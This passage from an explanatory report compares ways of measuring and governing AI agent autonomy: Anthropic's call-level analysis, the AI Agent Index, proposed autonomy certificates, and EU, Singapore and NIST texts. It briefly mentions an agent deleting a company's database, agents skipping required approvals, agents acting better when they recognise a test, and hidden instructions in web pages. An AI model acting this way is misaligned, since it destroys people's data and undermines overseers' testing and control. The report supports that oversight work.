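Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to analyse each tool call individually. Suppose 100 agents make 100 calls each, and 80 of those 10,000 calls are irreversible. Eighty agents might have sent one email each, or one agent might have sent all 80. The share of irreversible calls is 0.8% in both cases, but an agent that sent all 80 emails needs much more urgent attention.

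Sampling by call also gives long runs more weight. A coding agent that makes 200 calls is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as a booking agent that makes two, so the share of runs that include an irreversible action can differ from the 0.8% of calls that do. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

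Claude could only partly tell who set an agent's goals. It could read the instructions and conversation that came with each call, but if an agent schedules a job on Monday, its call on Tuesday may look like something a person ordered. An agent can also operate independently either because nobody reviews its work or because it chose the task, and the autonomy score doesn't separate the two.

A later Anthropic report analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Task horizon is easier to study in whole sessions, but these all come from one product.

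#### Why the scores need checking

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was. The 73% of calls it classified as involving a person is therefore an upper limit. If Claude made this mistake in a fifth of the calls that had no person involved, the true figure would be about 66%.

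Classification errors matter even more for rare events. If Claude misclassified just 0.8% of reversible actions as irreversible, it would report 0.8% even if every action were reversible. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions and made no other mistakes, a reported share of 0.8% would mean a true share of 1.6%. Anthropic validated its figures against internal data where it could, but it couldn't inspect its customers' data by hand. The share also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable.

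Claude may also make the same mistakes as the agent it is scoring, because that agent is Claude too. If the agent mistakes a real company for a simulated one, the scorer might too, and rate an attack as harmless. A sample that people have scored independently would help detect this. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

### Public documentation

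Customers and researchers usually have neither an agent's code nor its usage records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Its 45 fields for each agent were filled in from documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, without testing how the agents behave.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the safety and evaluation fields, the figure was 135 of 240 (56%). "None found" means only that they found nothing public, so a company may have safeguards it hasn't described. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

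| Control | Agents with public documentation, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The Index grades autonomy by the user's role, using the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed. Most agents get a range of levels. Claude Code is graded 1 to 4 because it can work like a simple chatbot in one mode and take many steps without approval in another. That range is accurate, but it excludes only one of the five levels.

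Two agents at the top of the scale also differ in ways that their levels don't show but the Index's other fields do. HubSpot's Breeze agents reach level 5 when an event, such as a change in a database, starts them automatically. They work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools. Perplexity's Comet, at levels 4 to 5, acts on the open web, where a page may contain hidden instructions, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it.

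Documentation also goes out of date, even for Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry describes permission prompts for running commands and editing files, but it needed updating within eight months because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

| Dimension | Code inspection of AutoGen programs | Anthropic's API records | AI Agent Index |
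|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Limits on rounds | Not visible in single calls | Planning depth, but not running time |
| Reversibility | Not scored | Estimated for each call | No separate field |
| Permission breadth | Actions and environment | The tool used, and apparent restrictions | Documented tools and sandbox |
| Check-in frequency | The human-input setting | Apparent human involvement | Approval rules and stop controls |
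| Self-directed goal setting | Not scored | Mixed into the autonomy score | Automatic triggers for some agents |

An auditor with access to an agent's documentation, settings and records could compare them. If every payment requires approval according to the documentation, but the records contain payments made without it, either somebody has changed a setting or the documentation is wrong.

### Autonomy certificates

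Feng and colleagues propose declaring an agent's autonomy in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company, would issue the certificate, and other developers and agents could read it.

1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
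2. The issuer runs its own private tests against the claims in the case.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. If the model, prompts, tools or environment change in a way that could alter the agent's behaviour, the certificate may no longer be valid and the developer has to renew it.

Giving an agent a new tool that can change a database could invalidate its certificate, and so could moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Minor changes could get a faster review, but a company that updates each of its 20 agents twice a month would still need 480 renewals a year.

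#### What the tests would measure

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a required success rate *T*, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a person or another AI agent helps it in later rounds, first with approvals, then with advice, then more directly, until it reaches *T*. The least help it needs to reach *T* determines its level.

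This procedure partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an agent completes 85% of the tasks alone. It is at level 5 if *T* is 80%, but at a lower level or none if *T* is 90%, although its behaviour is the same. A reckless agent that never asks for help and usually fails might not reach *T* in any round, so it would get no level even though it acts without supervision.

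It is also hard to prove that an agent never exceeds a level. An agent that skips a required approval in 1% of runs has a 65% chance of completing 43 test runs without skipping one (0.99⁴³). An issuer would need 299 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Agents may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

#### Whether one level is enough

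A certificate with one level can't convey everything in an autonomy profile. A developer could use it to learn how an agent works with its user, which helps when several agents have to cooperate. Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only level 1 agents would stall because each would be waiting for instructions. But the level doesn't show whether the agent can delete a backup or how long it may run. The specifications attached to the certificate might list the agent's tools, but anyone who reads only the level would miss them.

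A better certificate would set a separate ceiling *cᵢ* for each dimension. An agent with profile *p* would comply if:

*pᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ* for all five dimensions *i*

This doesn't require weights, because the issuer never has to decide whether a longer run is worse than a wider permission. An invented certificate for an agent that sorts invoices could look like this:

| Dimension | Ceiling | Change that would void it |
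|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Two hours or 300 tool calls per run | Removing the limit |
| Reversibility | Only changes that the bookkeeper can undo | Turning off snapshots |
| Permission breadth | Reading invoices and writing draft entries | Adding a payment tool |
| Check-in frequency | A person approves each batch of drafts | Approving batches automatically |
| Self-directed goal setting | No self-started runs | Letting the agent schedule itself |

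The developer can't guarantee all of these values, because the company using the agent issues its credentials and keeps the backups. That company would have to apply for the certificate too, or at least declare its own part. A certificate for Cursor alone couldn't have covered the access token in PocketOS's files. Certifying a single autonomy level would be cheaper, but it would leave out most of what went wrong at PocketOS.

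### What official texts require

The EU AI Act is binding law. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance. In the United States, NIST has requested comments on a possible project in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which imposes no duties.

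| Dimension | EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 14 | IMDA's main concepts and risk factors | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Omitted | Only as "multiple steps" in the description of an agent | Omitted |
| Reversibility | Reversing an output, but not its effects | Named | Omitted |
| Permission breadth | Omitted, though "risks" could include it | Named, as "action-space" | Named; the main subject |
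| Check-in frequency | Human oversight, but no frequency | Named, as part of autonomy | Human approval, but no frequency |
| Self-directed goal setting | Objectives, but not who sets them | Freedom to plan, but not to choose goals | Only the intent behind an action |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act provides no scale for those levels. Its preamble, quoted by Cihon and colleagues, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which is closest to how often an agent checks in with a person. Article 3 also mentions "explicit or implicit objectives". This covers agents that work out unstated details, but doesn't distinguish them from agents that start their own tasks.

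Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Because the article lists these three factors separately, a regulator could ask for strict oversight of a payment agent even if it has little autonomy. "Risks" and "context of use" could cover an agent's permissions and whether its actions can be reversed, but the article doesn't require companies to assess either.

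The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A recommendation to reject a job applicant is easy to reverse, but a command that has deleted a database can be reversed only if there is a backup, and a stop button doesn't help if the deletion is over in nine seconds. Article 14 requires confirmation before acting only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally verify a match.

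Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. Article 14 is broadly compatible with this because it requires the ability to intervene without specifying how often anyone must check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its finding that most testers approved a dangerous command supports the argument.

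Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so autonomy alone doesn't put it in that category. A coding agent with full access to a small company's database would probably not count as high-risk, while a much less autonomous program that ranks job applicants could.

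#### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched the first version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

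IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow, which depends partly on whether it can reach outside systems and whether it can write or only read. An agent that operates a computer through the screen has an especially large action-space because it can do almost anything a person could do on that computer. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on human involvement. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that plans its own work.

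IMDA's four degrees of human involvement draw on the user roles that Feng and colleagues described, but IMDA ties some of them to particular actions. In one degree, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. In the next, it stops for a person only when something fails or the stakes are high, such as before deleting a database or paying out more than a fixed sum. Under either degree, the agent would have needed a person's approval before the PocketOS deletion.

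IMDA tells organisations to assess, among other factors, whether an agent's actions can be reversed. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Version 1.5 adds monitoring of how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal a reviewer who approves everything within a second. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents.

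#### NIST's work on agent identity

In a new NIST paper, Booth and colleagues focus on how a company can identify an agent, decide what it may access, and trace its actions to the person who authorised them. They consider applying existing standards such as OAuth, which programs already use to grant limited access through tokens. The paper doesn't grade autonomy, although NIST ran the workshops behind ALFUS.

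Their questions cover several problems from the incidents of 2026. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how an agent can prove it has authority for a specific action. They also ask whether permissions can change when an agent gets a new tool, whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to record an agent's actions and intent in logs that nobody can secretly alter.

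Good answers to the paper's questions would help with the token that could delete PocketOS's database and the credential that OpenAI's agents shared. They wouldn't help restore data or limit how long an agent runs. The paper asks how to limit the damage after a prompt injection, but doesn't mention undoing an agent's actions.

According to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and has used them to shape a planned demonstration project. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside organisations, where a company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so an online shop would get little guidance on what to let a stranger's shopping agent do.
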